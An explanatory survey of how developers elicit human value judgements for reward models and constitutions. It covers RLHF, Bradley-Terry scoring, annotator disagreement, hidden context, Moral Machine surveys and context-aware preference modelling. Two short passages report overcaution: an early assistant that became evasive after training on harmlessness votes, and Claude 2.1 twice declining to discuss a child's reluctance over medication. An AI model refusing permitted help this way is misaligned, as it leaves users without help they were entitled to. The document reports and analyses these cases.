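# Eliciting human value judgements for reward models and constitutions

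## What do reward models and constitutions need to know about human values?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next words in a passage. At this stage, it may respond to a parent's question about a disobedient child with invented facts or abuse, because the text it learned from contains plenty of both. To make the model a good assistant, developers train it further, and for that they need a record of which replies people consider good.

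They keep this record in two main forms. A *reward model* is a second model, trained on human comparisons to score how good an AI's output is. A *constitution* is a written set of principles that developers use to train or judge an AI; OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Both depend on people's value judgements, meaning their answers to questions about what is better, worse, right or wrong. Researchers call collecting these answers elicitation. Anyone can ask a person which of two replies is better, but it is harder to know what the answer means.

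### From a comparison to a score

The best-known version of the reward-model procedure is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked alternative replies from the model, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model replied to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each reply, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

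Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons: nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a reply, so developers use recorded preferences as a stand-in. People can also often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) includes the prompt "my children are misbehaving and disobeying me, how should I handle it?" Suppose a model writes two replies. Reply A advises the parent to set clear rules and take away screen time whenever the children break them. Reply B advises the parent to sit down with the children and find out why they are misbehaving. A worker reads both and marks B as better.

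The worker may have had finer options than that. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that Anthropic's early data came from an eight-point scale that forced a choice, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena lets people declare a tie. In practice, nearly everyone reduces the answer to a pair for training, so the stored record consists of the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. It doesn't show how old the worker thought the children were or what the worker meant by "better".

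A formula published by the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952 turns such pairs into scores. It assigns each reply a number *r* and assumes that the probability of a person preferring B to A depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, a prediction that about 73 people in 100 would choose B. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction.

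Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the worker's actual choice. If the worker chose B, the penalty is about 0.31 and the scores barely change. If the worker chose A, the penalty is about 1.31 and the training algorithm moves the two scores towards each other by a much larger amount. Over many thousands of pairs, this amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

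The resulting number is easy to over-interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises developers to test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, and on the behaviour it produces, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute measure of goodness. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers B to A and C to B will very probably prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only score differences matter. Lambert also objects that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with any influence the screen layout had on the worker's choice.

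The instructions given to workers matter too. In an early project, Anthropic's researchers asked workers to choose the more harmless reply. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" is harmless, so the assistant trained on those choices became evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) later told the workers who tested their models to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The measured gap in harmlessness between the assistant trained only to be helpful and the one trained to be helpful and harmless then shrank. The researchers attributed this to the new instruction, which is plausible, but they had also switched to a different supplier of workers.

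### Judging by written principles

The same paper introduced the constitution as a training tool, used in two stages. In the first, a model drafts a reply to a provocative prompt, criticises the draft using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, a model, rather than a worker, compares replies.

In the second stage, the researchers would show a model the conversation with the parent, one principle, and replies A and B as the options of a multiple-choice question. One of the actual principles is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers would then use the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters, perhaps 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, as the label instead of a written answer.

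Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness this way, added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the combined set. The constitution in this design replaces the workers who would have judged harm, but it does not replace the reward model.

People now exercise their judgement in wording the principles, and in some decisions that look purely technical. The researchers say they chose the 16 principles ad hoc, for research purposes. When they let the model reason step by step before choosing, the probabilities it gave as training labels were close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the finished assistant tended towards extreme replies. Limiting these labels to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better. The engineers therefore decided how firmly a principle counts in a given case,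 and none of the principles covers this.

Constitutions have grown since. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it wants its model Claude to have. Claude itself uses the document to generate training material, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document written mainly for human readers, which the company trains towards and tests against. It combines a few hard rules with defaults that users can override, and it adds worked examples near difficult boundaries. OpenAI calls "Be honest" a good value "but not a complete decision procedure". A parent who asks whether they were right to shout at their son shows why: honesty and warmth recommend different sentences, and someone has to decide how the two combine. (OpenAI's answer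 is politeness without white lies of the kind that work against the user's interests.)

Company staff write most of these texts. Attempts to involve the public include Collective Constitutional AI, which drew principles from votes on an online platform, and OpenAI's collective alignment surveys.

### Four kinds of answer about one parent

A developer who wants help with the disobedient-children prompt could ask the same person several different questions. The answers below are invented, but each kind appears in real datasets.

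| Kind of answer | Example | What a developer learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | "Reply B is better than reply A." | A label for one pair of replies | The reason, and whether it holds for other families |
| Value | "With a child who won't listen, I look for what the child is upset about." | A criterion for checking any reply to this parent | When the criterion should give way, for instance to safety |
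| Principle | "The AI should respect a parent's authority." | A sentence that could go into a constitution | What the sentence requires in this conversation |
| Concept application | "Yes, suggesting a test for attention problems is medical advice." | How far a term in a rule reaches | Whether the suggestion is a good one |

Preferences, values and principles are value judgements at different levels of generality. A *concept-application judgement* is a person's judgement about whether a word or rule covers a case, and it can be independent of their views about what is good. For example, someone may believe that the parent badly needs to hear about attention problems and still agree that the suggestion counts as medical advice.

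In an example from Klingefjord and colleagues, Claude 2.1, an older model, picked the most relevant principle from a constitution at each turn of a conversation with a parent whose child refused his prescribed Ritalin. The principle it picked favoured the response that gave the least impression of medical authority. The model twice declined to give medical advice and sent the parent back to the doctor. A developer who dislikes this result could explain it in two ways. The principle may be too cautious, which is a question of value, or the model may have been wrong to treat talking through a child's reluctance as medical advice. Because this is a single dialogue chosen to make a point, it shows that the problem can arise but not how often.

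Researchers also use the word "values" in incompatible ways. Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". In their example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow intimacy, but only the wish for intimacy expresses a value. They consider preferences less fundamental, because preferences depend on how well someone currently understands the options. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, use "human values" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean a person's full set of detailed preferences rather than general goals like happiness or loyalty. Ouyang and colleagues avoid the term for their own results, writing that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers,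 rather than any broader notion of human values.

Taylor's definition is practical because a reply can be checked against a criterion such as "look for what the child is upset about" much more easily than against "family" or "respect". Its weakness, as Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote, is that the line between instrumental criteria and the rest is vague. For example, a parent may want calm at bedtime for its own sake, or just to get some sleep.

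### Ambiguity and disagreement

Two people can give opposite answers to the same question for reasons that call for opposite responses from a developer. One possibility is *ambiguity*, where answers differ, or nobody can interpret them, because the question has several readings:

- Ana pictures a four-year-old and chooses reply B, the talk.
- Ben pictures a fifteen-year-old and chooses reply A, the rules.

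The other is *disagreement*, where answers differ although people read the question the same way:

- Ana pictures a ten-year-old and chooses the talk, because children deserve a hearing.
- Ben pictures the same ten-year-old and chooses the rules, because parents should be obeyed.

In the first pair of answers, Ana and Ben might agree once someone mentions the child's age. The age each of them imagined is *hidden context*, meaning something that affected the answer but is not recorded in the data. In the second pair, more detail about the child will not resolve the disagreement, so the developer has to decide what an AI should do when people hold different values.

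A reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices best with a score difference of ln(60/40), about 0.41, whether the other 40 imagined a teenager or believe in obedience. The language model then learns to favour the talk for every parent, including parents of teenagers, the case those 40 people may have had in mind.

Klingefjord and colleagues think much apparent conflict over values is really ambiguity. They used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about contested prompts, including one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and asked which values were wiser in which situations. They report that only about 4 per cent of conflicts remained unresolved. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because participants judged whether one value was wiser than another after reading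 a story, written by GPT-4, that presented the move from one to the other as a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers themselves name the model's bias as a drawback. Irving and Askell expect some disagreement to survive any amount of reflection. In such cases, they advise that an AI should take an action that is reasonable on either view, or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

### The case for studying the people who answer

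Irving and Askell wrote their paper at OpenAI as an appeal to social scientists. Training AI by asking people a large number of questions about what they want can fail because the machine learning goes wrong or because people give poor answers. Almost all safety researchers were working on the machine learning. Irving and Askell argue that whether people give good answers is an empirical question, and that psychologists, political scientists and others who know how to run experiments on human judgement have the skills to settle it.

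The paper gives several reasons to expect poor answers from people. They tend to answer quick questions intuitively, which makes their answers prone to bias. Some questions need knowledge that the respondent lacks, such as whether a particular injury amounts to malpractice. Others need more reasoning than a person can do in the time. The correct answer may also depend on the community. For example, how much money a player in a trust game ought to return varies between groups. The paper therefore suggests that "Do you prefer A or B?" may be a worse question than "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?". Ideally, people would answer with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them, a condition philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The paper cautions, however, that real moral judgement is messy and may not converge on such an equilibrium.

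The paper proposed testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Because AI systems in 2019 could not argue in ordinary language, the proposed experiments used people in all three roles. Current models can argue in ordinary language, but questions about the judge remain, including whether training improves people's judging, whether groups judge better than individuals, and which kinds of question people are good at answering.

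In one informal trial, two experts debated a problem in theoretical computer science in front of a lay judge, with one expert assigned to lie. The judge picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question, not because the arguments were weak. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding because the judge had said too little during the debate to reveal it. In the next trial, the organisers allowed questions throughout and the judges identified the honest debater, though two informal debates on different questions prove little.

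Seven years later, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues repeated the appeal in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal. They describe the influence of cognitive science on leading AI systems as limited to date. Their organising questions include how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and how talking to AI changes people's own values. The two that bear most directly on elicitation are what AI should be aligned to and what human feedback signals measure. On the first, they hold that people's values depend on context, differ between cultures and shift over time, rather than being fixed and observable. If they are right, the worker's choice of reply B records a judgement made on one occasion, under one description of the family.

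On measurement, Voudouris and colleagues point to decades of research on distorted judgement. An irrelevant extra option can change which of two others people prefer. People's estimates shift towards a number mentioned beforehand, and people often stop looking once they find something good enough. In the parent's case, a third reply recommending a slap might make the screen-time reply look moderate and win it votes, without changing anyone's view of parenting. The organisers claim that the same distortions affect the feedback used to train commercial systems, but they give no data for this and acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied the older findings to judgements of open-ended text.

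## Why can the answer to a short question mean several things?

A person can answer "Which reply is better?" in a few seconds, but only by filling in much that the question leaves out. They imagine who is asking, decide what "better" means, choose from the replies shown even if they would prefer another, and judge each reply as a whole, including its length and layout. Because people do this differently, two people may choose the same reply for unrelated reasons, and even people who share every relevant value may disagree about which is better.

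### Four sources of ambiguity

The simplest reason is that people imagine different users or situations, as Ana and Ben did when they pictured children of different ages. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) define a situation broadly, as the combination of the user, the AI and the surrounding context, down to the user's mood and the AI's tone. They argue, from examples rather than experiments, that the same value can call for opposite precautions in different situations. Someone who cares most about the worst-off should want a loan system to err towards no, because bad debts push people into lasting poverty, but a diagnostic system to err towards yes, because an untreated illness is hard to put right. If asked in a survey only whether an AI should lean towards yes, that person could answer either way, depending on which system they pictured.

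An unstated standard causes a different problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the parent's case, the reply about rules and screen time is more actionable, and the reply about talking is arguably more supportive. Asking the same annotator again will not reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

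The option a person wants may also be missing. A worker may think the assistant should first ask how old the children are. If neither reply does so, the worker still has to pick one, and that choice will be recorded as a preference for talking or for rules.

Finally, a choice can reflect style as well as substance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors: judging longer answers to be more helpful, and preferring a fluent wrong answer. If the reply about talking is also longer and has neat headings, people may choose it for its length or headings rather than its advice.

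### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in two datasets for which they had each annotator's separate answer. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that count, 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. HelpSteer2's makers had removed the pairs with high disagreement from its original public release, so its users could not have seen some of this disagreement.

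The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs per dataset, and their labels agreed moderately well. One pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Class | Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
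| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | One way of refusing versus another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

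Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to matter much, but length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets.

Only the prompts with several valid readings are clear cases of ambiguity. One told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One reply described what such a server is like, while the other played the part and waited for a command. Many of the remaining cases could be ambiguity or disagreement. Another prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Someone who chose the short answer may dislike long ones, or may have pictured the person asking as standing in a shop. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the replies, so they could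 see how the replies differed but not what each annotator had in mind.

Reward models trained on these data still clearly favoured one reply when annotators disagreed. One model, trained on pooled HelpSteer2 ratings on a five-point scale, scored its favoured reply an average of 1.57 points above the other where annotators agreed, and 0.86 points above where most had called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points for diverging pairs, rising to 1.34 where annotators had strongly preferred opposite replies. Zhang and colleagues would want the scores for those strongly disputed pairs to be close.

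Work from 2026 classifies the causes differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and stresses that these interact. For example, people from different groups may systematically read the same unclear sentence differently, which makes an ambiguity look like a disagreement between groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) separates ambiguous meaning, subjective interpretation and plural values, which is closer to the distinction between ambiguity and disagreement. Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) describes hidden context in the choices of experts who compared two pieces of code on a quality the researchers had described. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines whether a different pool of annotators would have given different answers, and reports large differences on individual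 items that don't show up in rankings of a few systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues add a cause that the 2024 taxonomy lacks: some annotators have no preference to report and answer because the task requires it. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The choice of which annotators to keep can therefore change the verdict, although this doesn't show that the new verdicts are right.

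### What a reward model does with hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out mathematically what happens when a reward model learns from answers like these. Hidden context, in their sense, includes who the annotator is, which standard they applied and any lapse of attention. They proved that ordinary Bradley-Terry training then ranks options by *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of an option is its average rate of winning against the alternatives:

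$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose *a* over *b*. Dividing by the number of options doesn't affect the order, so adding up the win rates is enough.

The training algorithm adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. Raising an option's score raises its predicted wins against every other option, so an option with more total wins ends up with a higher score, regardless of who chose it or why.

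Suppose people compare three replies to the parent with disobedient children. Reply A recommends rules, reply B recommends a talk, and reply C says that the phase will pass. Sixty per cent of the people picture a teenager and rank A over B over C. The other 40 per cent picture a four-year-old and rank B over C over A, and nobody records which child each person pictured.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Sum |
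|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (talk) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (it will pass) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model puts B first, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these win rates gives B a score about 0.31 above A, so the model predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose B over A, when 40 per cent do. B scores higher because of reply C, which everyone ranks below B but 40 per cent rank above A.

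Reply A is what voting theory calls a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, treats it as a known defect of Borda count that it can pass over such an option. Still, B may well be the better choice for a single policy, because nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent rank A last. But the matter can be settled this way without anyone at the company having decided that it should be. And if the two groups differ only in the child they pictured, ranking the replies for all parents at once is a mistake under any voting rule.

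Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from users' choices about whether to see information on the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out. This saves the majority a small inconvenience but greatly disadvantages poorer students. A method that averaged the benefit over all users would keep the information in. The researchers prove that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone, because a user makes the same choice whether the preference is mild or strong. They also note that a system which gave full weight to intensity would cater to whoever held the most extreme preferences.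 If the effect of hidden context, such as a user's income, varies in the same way for every option, like random noise, then learning from comparisons ranks the options in the same order as averaging the benefit.

Voters can also gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent in the parent's case claimed to prefer C to B, the sums would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and their favourite, A, would win.

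The theorem holds under fairly strong assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume a finite set of options, unlimited data, and comparisons that sample every pair equally often. They let the reward model give any option any score, whereas a real reward model is a neural network that has to score similar replies similarly. They also add a small penalty on large scores so that a unique best fit exists. The result in the example depends heavily on sampling every pair equally often. If workers saw the pair A and B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would tie, and if they saw it more often than that, A would come first. Real replies also do not come from a fixed list of candidates, and the model that writes them changes while developers collect the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* takes this objection from Dai and Fleisig. The theorem is therefore best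 read as a description of how hidden context gets averaged in, not as a prediction of which reply a particular commercial model will favour.

The same researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's public comparison data, in which some workers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, where the instruction each worker had followed became hidden context. Each model then scored pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful output. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 per cent, and the combined model in 25.1 per cent. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with 49.5 per cent accuracy, so dropping the helpfulness data alone would not solve the problem.

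Siththaranjan and colleagues also built reward models that predict a spread of scores for each reply instead of one number. In one version, the reply itself accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half of the data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness half, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. Developers can therefore detect that their data is missing something, even if they don't know what.

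### When the answer people want is not on the list

The best-known case of a missing option concerns self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, built a website where visitors decided what a car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. In one scenario, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors had to choose one of the two outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors at once, including age, sex, fitness, social status and whether pedestrians were obeying the law. The researchers estimated the weight of each factor statistically from 39.61 million decisions.

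The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status were weaker. The researchers noted that the preference for the young clashes with German guidelines from 2017, which forbid distinctions based on personal features. They argued that policymakers should expect a backlash when a car kills a child, but not that policymakers must follow public opinion.

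Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the visitors had no way to say that a car should ignore such features. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned them to two versions of a simpler survey. One version forced a choice, for instance between killing men to save women and killing women to save men, where 87.7 per cent chose to save women. The other version added the option of treating both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent took it. Both results accurately record what people clicked, but a developer who saw only the forced choices could easily conclude that the public wants cars to favour women.

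In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the method affects the result, but argue that the new option had an unfair advantage because the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. A car that treats children and the elderly equally could just as accurately be described as one that will "indiscriminately kill" both. Bigman and Gray had anticipated the objection with a second study of 843 people, in which the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues calculate that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

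They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor after finishing the scenarios. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Equality was the most common answer for sex and fitness, where the original preferences had been weak. Most visitors kept their preference for humans, for more lives, for the young and for law-abiding pedestrians. The slider answers clearly contradicted the earlier choices only on social status. People had tended to save high-status characters but then said that status shouldn't count.

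The two teams largely agree about sex and fitness but conflict over age, where about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality. The sliders don't settle this conflict. Each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices, which may have pulled the final answer towards those choices, and the visitors had selected themselves. The surveys also used different questions, one about choosing between two particular crashes and the other about how manufacturers should program cars. A person could sincerely save the child in a particular crash and still reject age as a criterion in a general policy. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or different parts of an inconsistent one.

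*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to dilemmas closer to what people ask chatbots. The researchers took 307 two-option dilemmas, about half from film plots and half about AI systems in risky situations. To each they added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a new principle or an overlooked person. Five people judged each dilemma, and they chose one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the four options would give 50 per cent, so this is weaker evidence than it first looks. But people chose the compromise more than a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected by chance. They rarely chose either added option in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security.

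### Judging the result or the decision

Even if everyone pictures the same situation and has the options they want, a developer still needs a theory of what the click measures. The usual theory comes from work on robots and game-playing programs, where people compare two short clips of behaviour. In such tasks each step earns a *reward*, a number of points, and developers assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond instead to *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable results, the definition is:

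$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

*V* stands for the total reward that the best possible behaviour could still earn from a given position.

In one example from the research, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In a second clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash loses 100 points and a scrape loses 1. The first car has lost nothing yet, so its total reward is 0. But it started in a safe position worth 0 and ended in one worth −100, so its regret, which measures how far it fell short of the best possible result, is 100. The second car lost 1 point, which was the best result still possible, so its regret is 0. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second has the lower regret, and most viewers would probably choose the second.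 A developer who took that choice as a report of total reward would infer that scraping a wall earns more points than driving freely.

Under the usual theory, even unlimited comparisons can also fail to show which reward function is right. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Its best behaviour is to get there quickly. If it gained 1 point per step instead, its best behaviour would be to stay away from the goal for ever. Two clips of equal length would differ by the same total under both schemes, so every comparison between them fits both equally well. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret theory avoids this problem, because unlimited comparisons generated by regret let a developer recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one.

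The researchers then collected comparisons from online workers, using a delivery game on a grid with 50 points for arriving and a 50-point penalty for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than total reward did, and reward functions learned from those choices under the regret theory led to higher-scoring behaviour. A small game with known rules is a favourable setting for this theory, which assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues expect that assumption to hold less well where people lack expertise.

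For a chatbot, the two theories agree if the conversation ends with the reply, because both replies start from the same prompt and nothing follows. They differ when the conversation continues. If a reply only asks the parent how old the children are, a worker who scores the text alone may mark it down for giving no advice, while a worker who considers how the conversation will continue may think it the best possible reply.

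Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows up on this with three experiments meant to make people's choices fit whichever theory the developer intends to use. One displays extra figures beside the clips, one trains people before they start, and one rewords the question.

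## How can a question be written so that its answer has one reading?

An answer has one reading when the person who gave it and the developer who uses it have the same situation, standard and options in mind. Question writers can work towards this by stating missing details, offering answers that fit what people think, asking for reasons and asking follow-up questions. The evidence for these methods is uneven. Several of the main experiments measure how well a language model uses the extra information, which is easier to test than whether people understood the question better.

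### Stating the situation and the standard

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if the person means it to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Most questions about AI replies call for judgements that apply only in some circumstances. For example, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They propose first fixing a context, then asking which reply is better in it.

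Splitting the task this way helps to locate a reward model's mistakes. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in quality between two replies, $\hat\Delta$ the model's estimate, $c$ the real context and $\hat c$ the context someone assumed. Then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even with the right context. The second is how far its estimate moves because someone assumed the wrong context. Suppose the disobedient children are teenagers, for whom the reply about rules is better by 1 point. Given their age, the reward model scores that reply 0.8 points higher than the talk. But the developer assumed the children were four, and for that age the model scores the talk 0.5 points higher. The total error is 1.5 points, of which 0.2 comes from the model's judgement and 1.3 from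 the wrong age. Ordinary comparison data doesn't include the children's ages, so nobody can tell these two errors apart.

To test the idea, Pitis and colleagues needed examples in which the context alone determines which reply is better. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000, in pairs that share a prompt and two replies but have contexts that favor different replies. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The context is either a criterion, which is a sentence stating what matters, or a scenario, such as a project for a nutrition class or a business studies competition.

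In a small check on 100 samples, people's choices matched the intended answer 97 per cent of the time when given a criterion and 95 per cent when given a scenario. Annotators in ordinary preference data agree with each other only about 65 per cent of the time. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers deliberately made the right answer easy to see once the context was known. Still, the check is direct evidence that people can agree when a question supplies context they would otherwise have to imagine.

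Language models also did better with added context. Without it they scored about 50 per cent, as the design intended. GPT-4 Turbo rose to 90 per cent with a criterion and 75 per cent with a scenario, and every other model also did better with a criterion than with a scenario. This is probably because the reader of a scenario still has to work out what matters in it. If the same is true of people, a question writer who has room for only one extra sentence should probably use it to state the criterion.

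The gains were much smaller on real data. The researchers took 1,000 comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena and asked GPT-4 to guess a context for each from the prompt and the two replies. A reward model they had trained to use context agreed with the users 78.1 per cent of the time with the guessed context and 77.2 per cent without it. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the user had chosen before it wrote the context, agreement rose to 90.9 per cent. This may be because the right context matters a great deal, or because the context gave away the user's choice, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

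Irrelevant context can make judgements less accurate. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 288 artificial user profiles by combining 18 sets of values from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. Each profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. Reward models then had to pick the reply that suited the user from each pair of replies. The best model was right in 42 per cent of pairs without a profile and about 75 per cent with the full one. With only the relevant facts, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

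That last figure is high largely because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had answered correctly from the relevant facts. The drop to 75 per cent when the same facts sit among 200 others is more informative. Models also gave too much weight to style. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models favoured style by an average of about 33 percentage points, and a clear bias remained when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind. The users were synthetic, so the results show how well a model applies a profile, not whether a real person with those values would have made the same choice.

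Some models barely respond to context. When Pitis and colleagues prompted the smaller Llama 3 Instruct model to rate bad replies higher, its ratings still matched the ordinary preference in 86.5 per cent of pairs from one test set. A developer who carefully collects context therefore also has to check that the reward model uses it.

### Leaving room for "it depends"

A well-specified question may still leave out something a respondent needs, or offer only answers they reject. The self-driving car surveys showed how much one extra option can change a result, and how easily its wording can bias the answers. Another weakness of an "it depends" button is that the developer learns that the answer varies but not what it varies with.

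One alternative is to let people give a range. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked workers to mark the lowest and highest ratings they would accept for an item. A wide range means the worker is unsure, while narrow ranges at different points on the scale mean the workers are each confident but disagree.

The researchers computed two scores from the ranges. The ambiguity score is their average width. For the disagreement score, they took the share of one worker's range that another's covers and subtracted the share expected if the second range were placed at random, which on a scale from 0 to 1 equals the second range's width. They added up the results over the other workers, averaged them and reversed the sign.

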